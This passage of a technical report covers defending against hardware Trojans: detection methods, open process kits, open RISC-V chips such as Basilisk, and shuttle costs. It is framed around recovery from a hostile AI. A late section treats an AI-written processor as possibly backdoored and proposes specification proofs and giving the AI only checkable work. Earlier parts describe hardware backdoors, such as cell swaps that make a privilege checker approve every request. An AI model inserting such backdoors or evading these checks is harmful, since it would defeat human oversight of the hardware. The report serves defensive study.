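The last two rows of the table show the method's results on the original challenge. At 28 nm it found all six replaced cells, using the same images in which Puschner and colleagues had found three. The microscope had therefore recorded enough detail, and the older software was responsible for the three misses. At 65 nm the new method raised many false alarms because it mistook bright flaws in the images for vias. The older software had raised only six false alarms there, and the researchers recommend using both.

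They conclude that cells become harder to tell apart as features shrink, and they expect the trend to continue below 28 nm. The evidence comes from only one library per node. The 90 nm library had an identical pair of cells and the 65 nm library had none, so using an older node does not guarantee that all cells can be told apart, and a defender would have to check the particular library.

To show what the swaps could do, the team laid out Ibex, an open RISC-V processor, at 65 nm and at 28 nm. Three swaps at 65 nm and two at 28 nm, with no wires moved, made the circuit that checks a program's privileges approve every request. Any program could then read secret keys or bypass the checks that protect the operating system. The team simulated the altered processors but never manufactured them. This backdoor is always active, so a test in which an unprivileged program tries something forbidden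 would expose it. Hiding it behind a trigger would take many more swapped cells.

Designers can tell their software not to use the troublesome cells, since the same logic can be built from others. For the 28 nm Ibex, banning all nine cell types in the five identical pairs increased area by only 0.013% and power use by 0.022%, and affected timing by 0.047%. An attacker at the factory could still put in a banned cell, but no cell in the design would look like it, so an inspector could spot it. Defenders can also compare cells using a library's design files and, if those are public, can do so before any chip is made. However, a factory could get around the ban by redrawing the inside of a cell instead of using the library's version.

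### Scan chains and infrared images together

Many of these changes alter what the chip computes, so the obvious way to look for them is to test the chip. Most chips have a scan chain for this. The tester loads a pattern of bits into the registers, lets the logic between them process the pattern, and reads out the result. After enough patterns, the tester has a good idea of what logic lies between any two registers. A gate stuck at one value is easy to find this way because many manufacturing defects behave the same way. The altered random number generator passed its self-test, but a scan chain that reached its internal registers would probably have revealed bits that never changed.

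The number of possible patterns doubles with every bit in the scan chain, so nobody can try them all. An attacker could fake even a complete test by including an unaltered copy of the logic they changed, connecting it whenever the chip detects a scan, and switching back to the malicious version afterwards.

The untampered copy and the circuit that switches between the two copies take up space, though. Huang's *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* proposes combining the scan with infrared images of the same chip. The scan checks wiring too fine for infrared light to resolve, and the images limit how much extra logic the chip could contain to fake the scan. Because signals take time to travel, running the test at high speed also means that any logic used to fake the scan has to sit close to the circuit under test.

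The scan has to be harder to fake at smaller nodes. At 130 nm the images can nearly show single gates, so a simple scan may be enough. At 22 nm the tester has to make cheating harder, for example by splitting the chain into several segments and feeding each one patterns that can't be predicted from the others. Huang's aim there is a test that would take at least dozens of extra gates to fake. At the most advanced nodes, it would have to take hundreds.

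This is the most promising check that leaves the chip usable, but so far it is only a plan with some supporting images. Huang describes it as probabilistic. The images can mislead, the patterns cover only some of the possible states, and no one has yet formally proved how much logic a given test would force an attacker to add. It also works less well against some Trojans, such as a dormant trigger as small as the one in *A2*. That trigger does nothing during the scan, so the attacker can pass without adding a copy of the original logic, and at 22 nm it is too small to show up in the images.

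The owner also needs the manufacturer's cooperation, because manufacturers keep their test patterns secret and often disable the scan chain permanently after the factory test. A thief could otherwise use the chain to read out everything the chip holds. Huang suggests letting buyers run the scan themselves and then disable the chain.

### Listening to the power supply

A chip draws slightly more or less current depending on what it is doing, so extra activity can show up in its power use even when its outputs are correct. The measurement takes minutes and does not damage the chip. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, tested this on a small microcontroller running an encryption program. They recorded its power use 2,000 times with clean software and 2,000 times with tampered software. They then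 trained a neural network on clean recordings only, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged 93.2% of the tampered recordings when the threshold was set to raise false alarms on 1% of the clean ones.

The results behind this average varied widely with the type of tampering. The network caught almost every recording in which the tampering added a delay, but only 53% of those in which it flipped a single bit of the output. It caught none when the tampering was a hidden command, because the test never ran that command. The paper reports a score of 0 here, on a scale where guessing would give 0.5. Taken literally, that score means every tampered recording looked more normal than every clean one, so something other than the tampering, perhaps drift in the equipment, may have influenced the results. All the recordings came from one device in one session, and the team had changed the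 device's software, not its circuits.

For Trojans that change the circuits, Becker and colleagues put the limit of such measurements at one thousandth to one ten-thousandth of the chip's size. In a processor with a million gates, a Trojan smaller than 100 to 1,000 gates would probably escape detection, and two swapped cells are far smaller than that.

The method also needs chips that are known to be clean. A defender could record the power use of some chips from a batch, then take those chips apart and examine them under a microscope. If the chips matched the layout, their recordings could serve as the reference for the rest of the batch.

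### Leaving no room for a Trojan

Designers can also try to make a Trojan harder to insert. A chip normally has gaps between its cells, and several earlier studies had concluded that an attacker could not fit anything into a sufficiently full layout. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested this. Four teams, with 23 designers in total, received the layouts of six encryption circuits for an academic model of a 7 nm process. They tried to close the gaps without making the circuits slower or impossible to manufacture. Three experts then tried to insert 36 different Trojans into the layouts. Nobody made any chips.

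The defenders shrank the outlines, added useful components, and shifted cells to break up the remaining space. The original layouts used between 53% and 84% of the available sites, and the fullest of the new ones used between 88% and 95%. The attackers still placed every Trojan in every layout. But most of these attempts broke a manufacturing or timing rule, so a factory would probably have rejected them.

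After the contest, the attackers improved their software and tried again on the layouts of the three best teams. Of 108 attempts, 18 succeeded without breaking any rule, compared with one before. Knechtel and colleagues estimate that 84% would succeed with some repairs by hand, up from 45%. Each automatic attempt took only tens of minutes.

A full layout therefore won't keep out a capable attacker, but it may help an inspector. The attackers' most aggressive method made room by shrinking, removing or moving existing cells, and each change is another difference between the chip and its published layout. The contest did not measure how many of these differences an inspector would notice.

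### How many chips to destroy

The most thorough inspection destroys the chip, so a defender has to examine some chips and trust the rest. Suppose an attacker has altered a fraction f of a large batch, and a check of an altered chip finds the change with probability p. The chance that n checks of randomly chosen chips all miss it is

(1 − fp)ⁿ

If the attacker altered one chip in 100 and a check always detects an altered chip, 300 checks will miss the attack with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the attacker altered one chip in 10,000, the same 300 checks have a 3% chance of catching it. For a 95% chance, the defender needs roughly 3/(fp) checks, where f is the fraction of chips altered and p is the chance that a check detects an altered chip. In the one-in-10,000 case, that means destroying about 30,000 chips.

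The quality of each check matters as much as the number of checks. If p is one half, the rate at which Puschner and colleagues spotted replaced cells at 28 nm, 300 checks would have a 22% chance of missing an alteration present in one chip in 100. If the attacker has swapped a cell for one that looks identical, p is zero and no number of checks will help. Banning such lookalike cells at the design stage is therefore worth more than buying more microscopes, and much cheaper. At ten days per chip, the rate for a 20 mm² chip at 65 nm, inspecting 300 chips would take one microscope about eight years.

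An attacker can't always choose a small f. Changing the layout file alters every chip, so a single good check may be enough. A mask can hold dozens of copies of a small chip. If it holds 40 and the attacker changes one, f is 2.5%, and about 120 checks give a 95% chance of finding an altered chip. Rarer alterations are more likely to come from someone who swaps individual chips after manufacture. Infrared inspection suits that case better because the defender can check every chip instead of a sample.

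A defender who needs only a few computers is also safer than the 3% figure suggests, because a rare alteration will probably not be in any of them. Suppose the defender checks 300 chips perfectly, then builds ten computers using one unchecked chip in each. Whatever f the attacker picks, the chance that all the checks pass and at least one of the ten computers has an altered chip is at most about 1.2%. For 100 computers, it is at most about 11%.

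These figures hold only if the attacker can't influence which chips go to the microscope and which go into the computers. The defender should choose the sample after delivery by rolling dice, since an attacker might control a computer used to choose it.

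## Open process kits and the RISC-V chips made with them

An inspector needs a chip's layout to compare the chip with, but most layouts are secret. Even designers who want to publish a layout usually can't, because it includes the foundry's drawings of its standard cells, which foundries show only to customers who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Edwards, in *Google/SkyWater and the Promise of the Open PDK*, describes more than twenty years in which foundries guarded their process design kits with such agreements, license servers and password-protected download sites.

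Since 2020, three foundries have published kits for processes at 130 or 180 nm. Designers have used these kits to make RISC-V processors that an outsider can follow from source code to silicon. The most capable processor runs Linux, though at a clock speed typical of a personal computer in the early 1990s.

### What a kit contains

A process design kit (PDK) holds what a designer needs to lay out a chip for one factory's process. Its design rules set limits, such as the narrowest wire and the smallest gap the factory can print, and its electrical models predict how the transistors behave. The kit also supplies ready-made standard cells, memory blocks, and the larger cells that connect a chip to the outside world.

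*Open-source process design kit based on IHP-SG13G2 technology* (Herman, 2025) describes a kit with 84 standard cells from IHP, a German research institute with its own production line. Six files give each cell's logic function, speed and power use, outline and pin positions, transistor list, electrical simulation model, and full shape on every layer.

The full shapes matter most to an inspector. A layout file mainly records where each cell sits and how the wires run between cells. Adding the cell drawings lets anyone work out what the finished chip should look like, down to the vias inside each cell. Huang did this when laying design files over an infrared picture of a SKY130 chip. John McMaster, who photographs chips under a microscope, posted detailed pictures of a chip from the first SKY130 shuttle online, according to Zero to ASIC Course's *MPW* (2020). If the kit had been closed, the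 public would have had nothing to compare these pictures with.

Open drawings also let a defender look for altered cells, which a comparison of RTL and netlist would miss. Herman describes how software can extract a cell's transistors from its shapes, then use them to derive the cell's electrical behaviour and logic function. A defender could repeat this for all 84 cells with independent software and compare the results with the kit's own files. There are few enough cells for people to trace each one by hand.

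The finished chip will still not match the layout exactly. Foundries slightly distort the shapes on the masks so that they print accurately, and the shapes on the chip have rounder corners than those in the layout. An inspector has to tolerate small differences in outline, and a careful attacker might hide a small change among them.

### Three established kits and a newer one at 55 nm

SkyWater, an American foundry, released the first open kit, for its 130 nm process SKY130. *The Emerging Ecosystem of Open-Source IC Design* (Murmann, 2023) dates the release to November 2020. Google paid for much of the work, but Linux Pro Magazine's *Changing the Chip Industry* traces the idea partly to Jeff Carr, a co-founder of the cloud company DigitalOcean. Around 2018, Carr drove to the SkyWater factory and asked how much it would cost to buy. Carr didn't buy it, but made a connection there that helped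 to produce the kit.

GlobalFoundries, a much larger company, followed in 2022 with GF180MCU, a 180 nm process for microcontrollers. Google (2022) lists two libraries of standard cells, transistors for up to 10 volts, and four sizes of memory block. The largest block stores only 512 bytes, so a designer would need 128 of them for a modest 64-kilobyte cache. Users have begun designing larger memories and faster cells to fill such gaps.

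IHP's SG13G2 is also a 130 nm process. IHP developed it for very fast radio circuits, which use a special type of transistor. Processors don't need these transistors, and a cheaper version of the process, SG13CMOS, leaves them out.

Progress towards smaller nodes has been slow. Google (2022) announced an open kit for SkyWater's 90 nm process in July 2022, but in October 2025 most of the main open kits were still for 130 or 180 nm. That month ICsprout, a foundry that the Zhejiang provincial government and Zhejiang University set up in 2021, published a kit for its 55 nm process. F-Si, a foundation that promotes open chip design, had reported prices of $1,400 to $5,600 per square millimetre.

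At release, ICsprout described the 55 nm kit as a preview that had not passed full tests in silicon, and prohibited its use for commercial mass production. A more important limitation for inspection is that the published cells came without their layout files, according to the release note, ECOS Team's *ICsprout 55nm Open Source PDK Officially Released!* (2025). A designer had each cell's outline and pins, which are enough to place and connect cells, but an inspector would not know what should be inside them. The team promised to release the missing content gradually.

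Even with complete cell drawings, a 55 nm chip would be harder to inspect. If cell height scales with the node's name, a 55 nm cell is about 1.3 to 1.6 µm tall. Huang's infrared scanner resolves roughly 2 µm and would blur neighbouring cells together, although a stronger lens might separate them. The chip would, however, be faster and have better connections. ECOS Team (2025) planned an open 55 nm controller for DDR3, a type of memory once standard in personal computers, after using its own open tools for four successful designs at 110 nm.

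### From RTL to layout with open tools

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens sell between 75 and 90% of the world's chip design software, according to estimates cited by Linux Pro Magazine. The open alternative is a chain of separate programs, which Efabless, an American company that organised shuttle runs, packaged as OpenLane. Many designers now use its successor, LibreLane, which Gaber (2025) introduced in *Announcing the Release of LibreLane*.

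The first program, Yosys, reads the RTL, represents it as large blocks such as adders and selectors, and gradually breaks these into simple logic. A companion program, ABC, then simplifies the logic and chooses standard cells from the kit to build it. The result is a netlist.

OpenROAD turns the netlist into a physical arrangement. It lays out the power supply, positions each cell, and routes the wires through the metal layers. KLayout, a layout editor, then inserts the full drawing of each cell and writes the layout file.

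KLayout also runs two checks. A design rule check (DRC) looks for shapes that the factory can't print reliably, such as wires that are too close together. A layout-versus-schematic check (LVS) finds the transistors and connections in the shapes, regardless of how the layout was made, builds a netlist from them, and compares it with the intended one. KLayout can also subtract one layout file from another, leaving only the shapes that differ, so it's easy to see whether anyone has edited a file.

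Commercial tools still produce better chips. In *Basilisk*, Scheffler, Sauter and colleagues (2024) improved Yosys until their design's area and longest signal delay were both within 50% of a commercial program's results. But OpenROAD has worked well enough for commercial chips at nodes from 180 nm down to 12 nm.

The last program in the chain is usually closed. Foundries require a final check with an approved tool such as Siemens's Calibre, and Cadence's SKY130 shuttle requires Cadence's own checker. A tampered checker could pass a bad layout or reject a good one. But a checker only needs to read the layout file, so the designer can give it read-only access and compare the file's hashes before and after the check.

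### Catching a tampered design tool

Synthesis gives a tampered tool its best opportunity, because the netlist looks nothing like the RTL and is far too large to read. Equivalence checking addresses this. A program first pairs each register in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist. Suppose x stands for the current contents of all the registers and inputs. The RTL computes a register's next value as some function f(x), and the netlist computes it as g(x). The program then searches for an x that satisfies

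f(x) ≠ g(x)

If no such x exists for any register or output, the two versions always behave identically from the same starting state. A Trojan that counts or waits needs registers of its own, which would have no counterpart in the RTL. Synthesis sometimes duplicates or merges registers for good reasons, so a person may have to examine some mismatches.

A search over 100 bits covers about 10³⁰ combinations, too many to try one by one. Modern solvers analyze the logic and rule out huge groups of combinations at once. When no solution exists, many can also produce a proof of that, which a much simpler program can check. The defender then has to trust only the checker, which can be short enough to read and can run on several unrelated computers.

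LVS checks the next step, from netlist to layout, and inspection checks the step from layout to silicon. A defender who completes all three checks has verified the chip against its RTL without trusting the synthesis or routing software. Scheffler and colleagues consider it a main advantage of open hardware that outsiders can reproduce the layout, audit how the designers made it, and verify it against the RTL.

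Several groups could also check the layout as they would a reproducible software build, by running the same versions of the open tools on computers of different makes and ages and comparing hashes of the resulting files. They must keep details such as random starting values the same so that untampered tools produce identical files. IHP (2026) already asks designers on its open runs for most of what another group would need, including the repository, the exact version of the kit, the final layout and the netlist.

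Matching hashes would not expose a backdoor in the tools' public source code, because every group would reproduce it. To find one, a defender needs independently written tools. Two routing programs will never draw the same layout, but the defender can check each layout against the same netlist. Magic, another program in the open flow, could also extract the circuit from the shapes to check KLayout's result.

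Two tools may be less independent than they seem. If both load a corrupted outside library, of the kind Hashmat and colleagues attacked, they can produce the same false report. None of these methods will find a backdoor already in the RTL.

### What a shuttle run costs

Most small projects can't afford their own set of masks, so they join a shuttle run, in which many designs share one set and its cost. Prices vary with the process and the organiser. The table lists 2026 prices from wafer.space, which runs GF180MCU shuttles, and Europractice, which arranges manufacturing for universities and companies. It also includes Cadence's launch terms from SkyWater's *Lowering Barriers to Silicon*.

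| Shuttle | Process | Price | Chips delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| wafer.space, full slot (20.1 mm²) | GF180MCU, 180 nm | $8,000 | 1,000 |
| wafer.space, quarter slot (4.9 mm²) | GF180MCU, 180 nm | $3,000 | 1,000 |
| Cadence, up to 18.6 mm² | SKY130, 130 nm | $10,000 | 40 |
| IHP, without radio transistors | SG13CMOS, 130 nm | €1,000 to €1,500 per mm² | 20 to 40 |
| IHP, with radio transistors | SG13G2, 130 nm | €2,800 per mm² | 20 to 40 |

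IHP's prices apply to designs that the customer agrees to publish. *Low Cost Open Source MPW Access with IHP 130nm BiCMOS OpenPDK* (Grabinski, 2025) gives 20 chips as the basic quantity, while Europractice lists 40 as IHP's default.

The price per square millimetre of the SG13CMOS run depends on the total area customers book. For totals between 100 and 150 mm², IHP divides €150,000 by the area, so the price falls from €1,500 to €1,000 as bookings increase. IHP quotes no price for less than 100 mm². A defender could apparently buy a whole run for about €150,000. Closed processes at small nodes cost far more. Europractice charges €18,975 per square millimetre at GlobalFoundries' 22 nm node and €31,240 at 12 nm, about 13 and 21 times the €1,500 IHP charges at 100 mm².

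Most of these chips arrive as bare pieces of silicon, so an inspector can examine both faces before they are packaged. For $1,500, wafer.space will mount 1,000 chips on small circuit boards and connect them with fine wires, but this normally leaves the back of each chip against the board, where an infrared camera can't see it. For an extra charge, IHP can add solder bumps so that the chip can be mounted face down, which would leave the back exposed.

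Batch size also limits how many chips a defender can destroy in testing. Destroying 300 chips from a batch of 1,000 leaves 700 to use, but a batch of 20 is too small for that many tests. Small batches matter less if the shuttle's masks hold only one copy of each design, because one thorough inspection could then find a change to the masks.

### How long the chips take

IHP quotes about six months for SG13CMOS and eight for SG13G2, but Tiny Tapeout's published dates imply longer waits for IHP chips. Tiny Tapeout puts hundreds of small designs on one chip and sends it to whichever shuttle is available. It expected chips from its last three public IHP runs nine to eleven months after the design deadline. The expected wait is six to nine months for the SkyWater runs that closed in 2026 and about five months for the public GlobalFoundries runs.

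Designers had to submit their layouts for the first wafer.space run by 3 December 2025 (Ansell, 2025, *Less than 48 hours to go!*). Ansell (2026), in *Run 1 Wafers Have arrived*, announced the finished wafers about 25 weeks later, on 28 May 2026, after 12 weeks at GlobalFoundries. The other 13 weeks or so presumably went on checking and combining the designs, making masks and shipping. A government that gave the work priority could probably shorten those stages more easily than the 12 weeks of processing.

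According to Tiny Tapeout, ChipFoundry runs its SKY130 shuttles only if customers fill at least half the slots. Otherwise, those customers wait for the next shuttle.

### What happened when Efabless closed

For several years most small projects reached SkyWater's factory through Efabless. The company combined their designs into shared manufacturing runs, called shuttles, and supplied a standard frame called Caravel, with a small RISC-V processor and external connections. Google's free shuttle program alone produced 360 designs from more than 600 submissions.

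Efabless closed in early 2025 after an expected funding round fell through. Tiny Tapeout's *Efabless shuts down* lists three shared chips affected by the closure. TT08 was awaiting packaging, TT09 was still in SkyWater's factory, and TT10 was not yet complete.

Tiny Tapeout obtained 200 TT08 chips through ChipFoundry and shipped them in December 2025, almost 15 months after the design deadline, compared with seven and a half months for the previous chip. TT10 never went to the factory. In September 2025, Tiny Tapeout (2025) thought the original TT09 was unlikely to be finished, but had submitted the design again through Cadence. Tiny Tapeout's shop was selling a TT09 kit by late November 2026, perhaps with chips from that second attempt.

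Several organisations stepped in after Efabless closed. Jeff DiCorpo and Mohamed Kassem started ChipFoundry, which bought Efabless's patents and technology in September 2025 (ChipFoundry, 2025). Cadence began its own SKY130 service. Tim Ansell founded wafer.space because the closure had left the community without a clear path to fabrication, as he explained in *We're live!* (2025). By the end of 2025, Tiny Tapeout had sent 12 chips to three factories, according to its *2025 Year in Review*.

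Small customers lost their usual way of ordering chips even though SkyWater's factory and published kit were intact throughout. A defender should therefore arrange direct access to a foundry in advance, or at least know several intermediaries.

Tiny Tapeout could rebuild most of the stranded digital designs with IHP's kit because RTL doesn't depend on one factory's process. Analog circuits depend on the details of each process, so they could not be moved this way. Tiny Tapeout opened the IHP run on 12 March 2025 and closed it 16 days later with 547 designs. German public money had paid for the run, so Tiny Tapeout could only lend the chips, for up to two years, to people in the European Union and Switzerland.

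### Basilisk, an open chip that runs Linux

Basilisk is a chip from ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna, made in IHP's 130 nm process. *Basilisk* (Sauter, Benz and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest chip so far with open RTL, open tools and an open process kit. The chip covers 34 mm² and contains 2.7 million gate equivalents, a unit based on the area of one simple logic gate. According to PULP Platform's *Are open source digital design flows ready for mainstream?* (2024), the design took six months, although the team started from an existing processor core and chip platform.

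Basilisk's 64-bit RISC-V core, CVA6, takes up almost half the area inside the ring of connection pads. The chip also has a 64-kilobyte cache, a controller for two external memory chips, four USB ports, and a video output for screens of 1024 by 768 pixels. A link between chips carries 62 megabits a second. The designers chose the old USB 1.1 standard because it needs only digital logic, while later versions need specialised analog circuits. All the software from power-on to a running Linux system is also open.

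Basilisk reaches 62 MHz at its normal 1.2 volts. Raising the supply to 1.64 volts brings it to 102 MHz, though running so far above the normal voltage would probably shorten the chip's life. It is most efficient at 0.88 volts and 10 MHz, where it performs 18.9 million floating-point operations per second per watt.

Most of this slowness comes from the old process. A signal in Basilisk passes through at most 51 gates in one clock cycle, compared with 46 in a similar chip that Basilisk's designers implemented with commercial tools. By this measure, the open tools reduce the speed by about a tenth.

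In *Basilisk*, Sauter, Benz and colleagues (2024) report that an unmodified open flow produced a netlist with an estimated speed of 33 MHz, which they raised to 77 MHz before layout. They changed Yosys to use simple selectors where it had been building general-purpose shifting circuits. They also gave ABC a lookup table of nearly optimal circuits for small functions, so it didn't have to work each one out. The new ABC script alone cut the longest path from 149 gates to 54. Software that rewrites a circuit this thoroughly could easily hide a few extra gates in it, so a defender should always run the equivalence check.

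Synthesis took about two hours and needed 7.4 gigabytes of memory. Placement and routing took another 24 hours on a 2.5 GHz Intel server processor of a type introduced in 2012. A defender could therefore repeat the work on computers that have been in storage since long before the AI existed. Basilisk could not repeat it, so the first checkable chips will have to be designed on computers that nobody can fully check. Basilisk's clock is 40 times slower than the server's, and the type of memory chip it uses holds megabytes rather than gigabytes.

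At IHP's SG13CMOS prices, a batch of 20 to 40 chips of Basilisk's size would cost between €34,000 and €52,000, or roughly €900 to €2,600 per chip. An infrared scan would take a few minutes. One electron microscope would image the whole chip in about 23 days at the rate of 16 hours per square millimetre that Puschner and colleagues needed at 90 nm. The larger cells at 130 nm should allow a faster microscope setting.

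### Smaller open chips

Sauter and colleagues compare Basilisk with five other 130 nm chips designed with open tools. None of the five is the kind of processor that runs a full operating system.

| Chip | Kit | Area (mm²) | Logic (thousand gate equivalents) | Speed (MHz) | Layout time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basilisk | IHP | 34.4 | 1,140 | 62 | 24 |
| HEP | closed | 13.7 | about 230 | 25 | – |
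| Ghazi | SKY130 | 6.9 | about 200 | 12.5 | – |
| MLEM | IHP | 5.0 | 102 | 80 | 0.9 |
| Ibtida | SKY130 | 2.6 | 94 | – | – |
| GreenRio | SKY130 | 2.0 | 53 | 80 | 2.0 |

The logic column leaves out memory blocks. HEP's designers used open tools but a closed process kit, so an outsider can't work out from public files how its cells should look.

MLEM is a simple microcontroller made with the improved tools from the Basilisk project. It has less than a tenth of Basilisk's logic and a slightly faster clock. A defender could repeat its layout in under an hour of computing. Imaging all 5 mm² with an electron microscope, at 16 hours per square millimetre, would take a little over three days. For jobs that don't need Linux, a chip like MLEM is much easier to check than one like Basilisk.

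KianV, a 32-bit RISC-V design on the first wafer.space run, can also run Linux, so Linux may not need a chip as large as Basilisk. KianV fits in a slot of about 20 mm² at 180 nm, which cost $7,000 for 1,000 chips. A 32-bit core does less work per instruction on large numbers, but at $7 each, a defender could sacrifice hundreds of chips. For larger systems, the Leibniz Association's *Open chiplet design* describes IHP's open kit for mounting several chips on a shared silicon base. This could let a designer combine small chips after inspecting each one.

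### The Baochip-1x and its closed parts

In bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x*, Huang estimates that open silicon could take more than a decade to produce economically competitive chips, so the Baochip-1x uses TSMC's closed 22 nm process and keeps as much of the design open as possible. Its main RISC-V core runs at 350 MHz, more than five times Basilisk's normal speed, and four small cores for input and output run at 700 MHz. It has 2 megabytes of working memory, 4 megabytes of permanent storage and a memory management unit, which keeps programs out of each other's memory and is rare in chips of this size.

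Huang could not have paid for 22 nm masks on his own. Crossbar, a company developing a security chip, asked him for advice on open-source strategy and in return let him put a processor in unused space on the chip. Crossbar and Baochip therefore sell the same silicon with different processors switched on. The Baochip version still contains Crossbar's proprietary ARM processor, which the manufacturer disables with fuses during testing.

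The RTL for every part that computes on data is public. The closed parts include the framework for the bus that carries data around the chip, the electrical interface for USB, the clock generator, the voltage regulators and the input and output pads. Huang compares these to wires, because data should come out of them exactly as it went in. A tester can confirm this for a broad range of cases, but Huang accepts that such tests can't rule out a backdoor.

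The bus seems the most serious of these gaps. It carries data between the processor and the rest of the chip, so a malicious version could alter that data when a rare pattern appears, and no practical test could try every pattern. The closed kit is also a problem because an outsider can't turn the public RTL into the layout of the actual chip. Infrared images can still put an upper limit on how much extra memory or logic could be hidden in the chip, as Huang's measurements of its memory showed, but an inspector can't compare the chip with a layout cell by cell.

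Publishing the RTL has already been useful because it let outsiders examine the code, which they can't do with an ordinary closed security chip. Soon after the announcement, a reader of Huang's blog pointed out that Crossbar's circuit for AES encryption seemed to use a defence against power measurements that researchers had broken in 2005. Huang had not designed that circuit and thought the reader could well be right. Crossbar later published a response defending its design choices.

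Baochip sold a small circuit board with the Baochip-1x on it for $9.50 in early 2026, then stopped taking orders until it could confirm another production run. The chip has its own full set of production masks, so the factory could make millions if there were enough demand. A defender could get the Baochip-1x in quantity much more easily than Basilisk, though Basilisk is easier to trace from source to silicon.

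Google-backed OpenTitan takes a similar approach to a narrower task, publishing designs for a root of trust, a small security chip or block that holds keys and checks software before a computer runs it. By 2024 the project had sent its first chip to the factory, but none of its designs was open from RTL to layout. Scheffler and colleagues add that a trustworthy security block doesn't make the rest of a closed computer trustworthy.

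### Letting an AI design the processor

AI systems now operate commercial design software, and a defender with few chip designers might want one to write the processor too, which could save months. But anyone recovering from a hostile AI has good reason to check another AI's RTL before accepting it.

Equivalence checking can't settle this, because it compares later stages with the RTL, and here the RTL itself is in doubt. The defender needs a reference that the AI didn't write, such as RISC-V's published specification. A proof tool can show that each instruction changes the registers and memory as the specification requires and changes nothing else. The second part is essential because a backdoor might be an extra instruction that isn't in the specification.

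Even a core that passes could leak a secret key through the timing of its calculations, or contain a debugging port that is always open. People would still have to read the RTL, which is far more realistic for a chip like GreenRio than for one like Basilisk.

A safer plan is to use an offline copy of a processor design that people wrote and studied before the incident, and to give the AI only work that a simple program can check. For example, an AI could search for equivalence proofs, because the proof checker would reject a false one. It could also look for a faster netlist, provided the defender checks the result against the original RTL and forbids lookalike cells. People should write the proof checker and decide what the AI has to prove.

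## Old process nodes: how fast they can be and who can still make them

Basilisk runs at 62 MHz in a 130 nm process. In 2002 Intel sold a 130 nm Pentium 4 that ran at 3,066 MHz. Comparing Basilisk with a similar chip made with commercial tools changed little except the tools, so it didn't test how much the old process slows Basilisk, even though it made the process look like the main cause. Commercial processors of past decades are a better guide to what an old node allows, because large teams spent years tuning them by hand.

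### What engineers got out of each node

Many processors from different decades have run Dhrystone, a short test program of whole-number arithmetic and text handling that Reinhold Weicker wrote in 1984. A score of 1 VAX MIPS means 1,757 iterations a second, the speed of a VAX 11/780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s. Performance Database Server's *Dhrystone 2.1 and 1.1 MIPS Results* warns that the program is too small to test memory outside the processor's cache, and that compilers can easily optimise for it. The scores are still good enough to compare chips whose speeds differ by a factor of ten.

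Most of the scores below come from prog.world's *Dhrystone benchmark*, and the details of the Pentiums up to the MMX come from Shirriff's *Standard cells* (2024).

| Processor | Node | Transistors | Clock (MHz) | Speed (VAX MIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOS 6502 (1975) | 8 µm | 4,237 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Intel 386 (1985) | 1.5 µm, later 1 µm | 285,000 | 40 | 13.7 |
| DEC Alpha 21064 (1992) | 750 nm | 1.7 million | 200 | – |
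| Pentium (1993) | 800 nm | 3.1 million | 66 | about 80 |
| Pentium, second version | 600 nm | 3.3 million | 100 | 122 |
| Pentium MMX | 350 nm, later 280 nm | 4.5 million | 200 | 276 |
| Pentium III | 180 nm | 28 million | 1,000 | 1,595 |
| Pentium III, last version | 130 nm | 44 million | 1,200 | 1,907 |
| Pentium 4 | 130 nm | 55 million | 3,066 | 4,012 |

Three of the scores need caveats. *Dhrystone (+other) Benchmark* (Richardson, 1985) is the source for the 6502. It lists 36 rounds a second, on an earlier version of the test, for the Commodore 64, a home computer with a close variant of the chip. The 386 score is for AMD's 40 MHz copy, since Intel's own version stopped at 33 MHz. The score for the first Pentium is an estimate, scaled by clock speed from the 100 MHz model.

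From the 386 to the Pentium 4, the node shrank by a factor of about eight and the score rose almost 300-fold. Part of this gain came directly from smaller transistors, which make logic gates faster. Halving transistor length from 3 µm to 1.5 µm cut the shortest gate delay from 1,000 picoseconds (ps, trillionths of a second) to 200 ps, according to Intel figures in Shirriff's *Die shrink* (2020). Smaller transistors also let designers fit more on a chip, and they used the extra ones for caches and for working on several instructions at once.

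The effect of design is clearest between chips made on the same or nearly the same node. DEC's Alpha (750 nm) and the first Pentium (800 nm) appeared within about a year of each other. The Alpha had roughly half as many transistors and three times the clock speed, but used more power. At 130 nm, the Pentium 4 scored about twice as high as the Pentium III.

### Why Basilisk is slower than a chip from 1992

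Basilisk's process node alone can't explain its clock speed. The Alpha's clock was three times faster, although its node was almost six times coarser. The 600 nm Pentium also had a faster clock.

Basilisk's delay per gate also suggests that its gates run far slower than 130 nm transistors allow. At 62 MHz a clock cycle lasts 16.1 ns, and the longest path has 51 gates, which comes to about 316 ps per gate, including wiring. Gates in Intel's 1.5 µm process took as little as 200 ps in the 1980s. The comparison is uneven, because Intel's figure is a minimum and Basilisk's gates have to drive long wires and other gates.

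*Achieving 550 MHz in an ASIC Methodology* (Chinnery, Nikolić and Keutzer, 2001) identifies factors that make hand-tuned chips faster than chips laid out by software in the same process. The table gives the paper's estimates of how many times faster each factor could make the hand-tuned chip.

| Factor | Against a poor automated design | Against the best automated design |
|---|---|---|
| Pipelining and logic design | 4.2 | 1.0 |
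| Process variation and access to the best process | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Dynamic logic | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Clock wiring and registers | 1.4 | 1.15 |
| Placement of blocks and cells | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| Sizes of transistors and wires | 1.25 | 1.05 |

The largest factor, pipelining, divides the work on each instruction into stages separated by registers, so that several instructions can be in progress together. The length of a clock cycle is then roughly

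T = L/n + h

where L is the total delay of the logic, n is the number of stages, and h is the time lost in each stage to registers and to imperfect timing of the clock. Chinnery (2013), in *High Performance and Low Power Design Techniques for ASIC and Custom*, measures these delays in units of one inverter driving four others. The model takes L as 180 units and gives h as 10 units for a typical automated design and 2.5 for a hand-tuned one. Basilisk's core has six stages, so a typical automated version would need 180/6 + 10, or 40 units per cycle. The Pentium 4 had 20 stages, and hand-tuning would bring its cycle down to 180/20 + 2.5, or 11.5 units. That makes the clock about three and a half times faster in the same process.

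When a processor wrongly predicts which way a program will branch, it has to discard the instructions it has started on the wrong path, and a deeper pipeline holds more of them. By the scores above, the Pentium 4 did about a fifth less work per clock tick than the last Pentium III.

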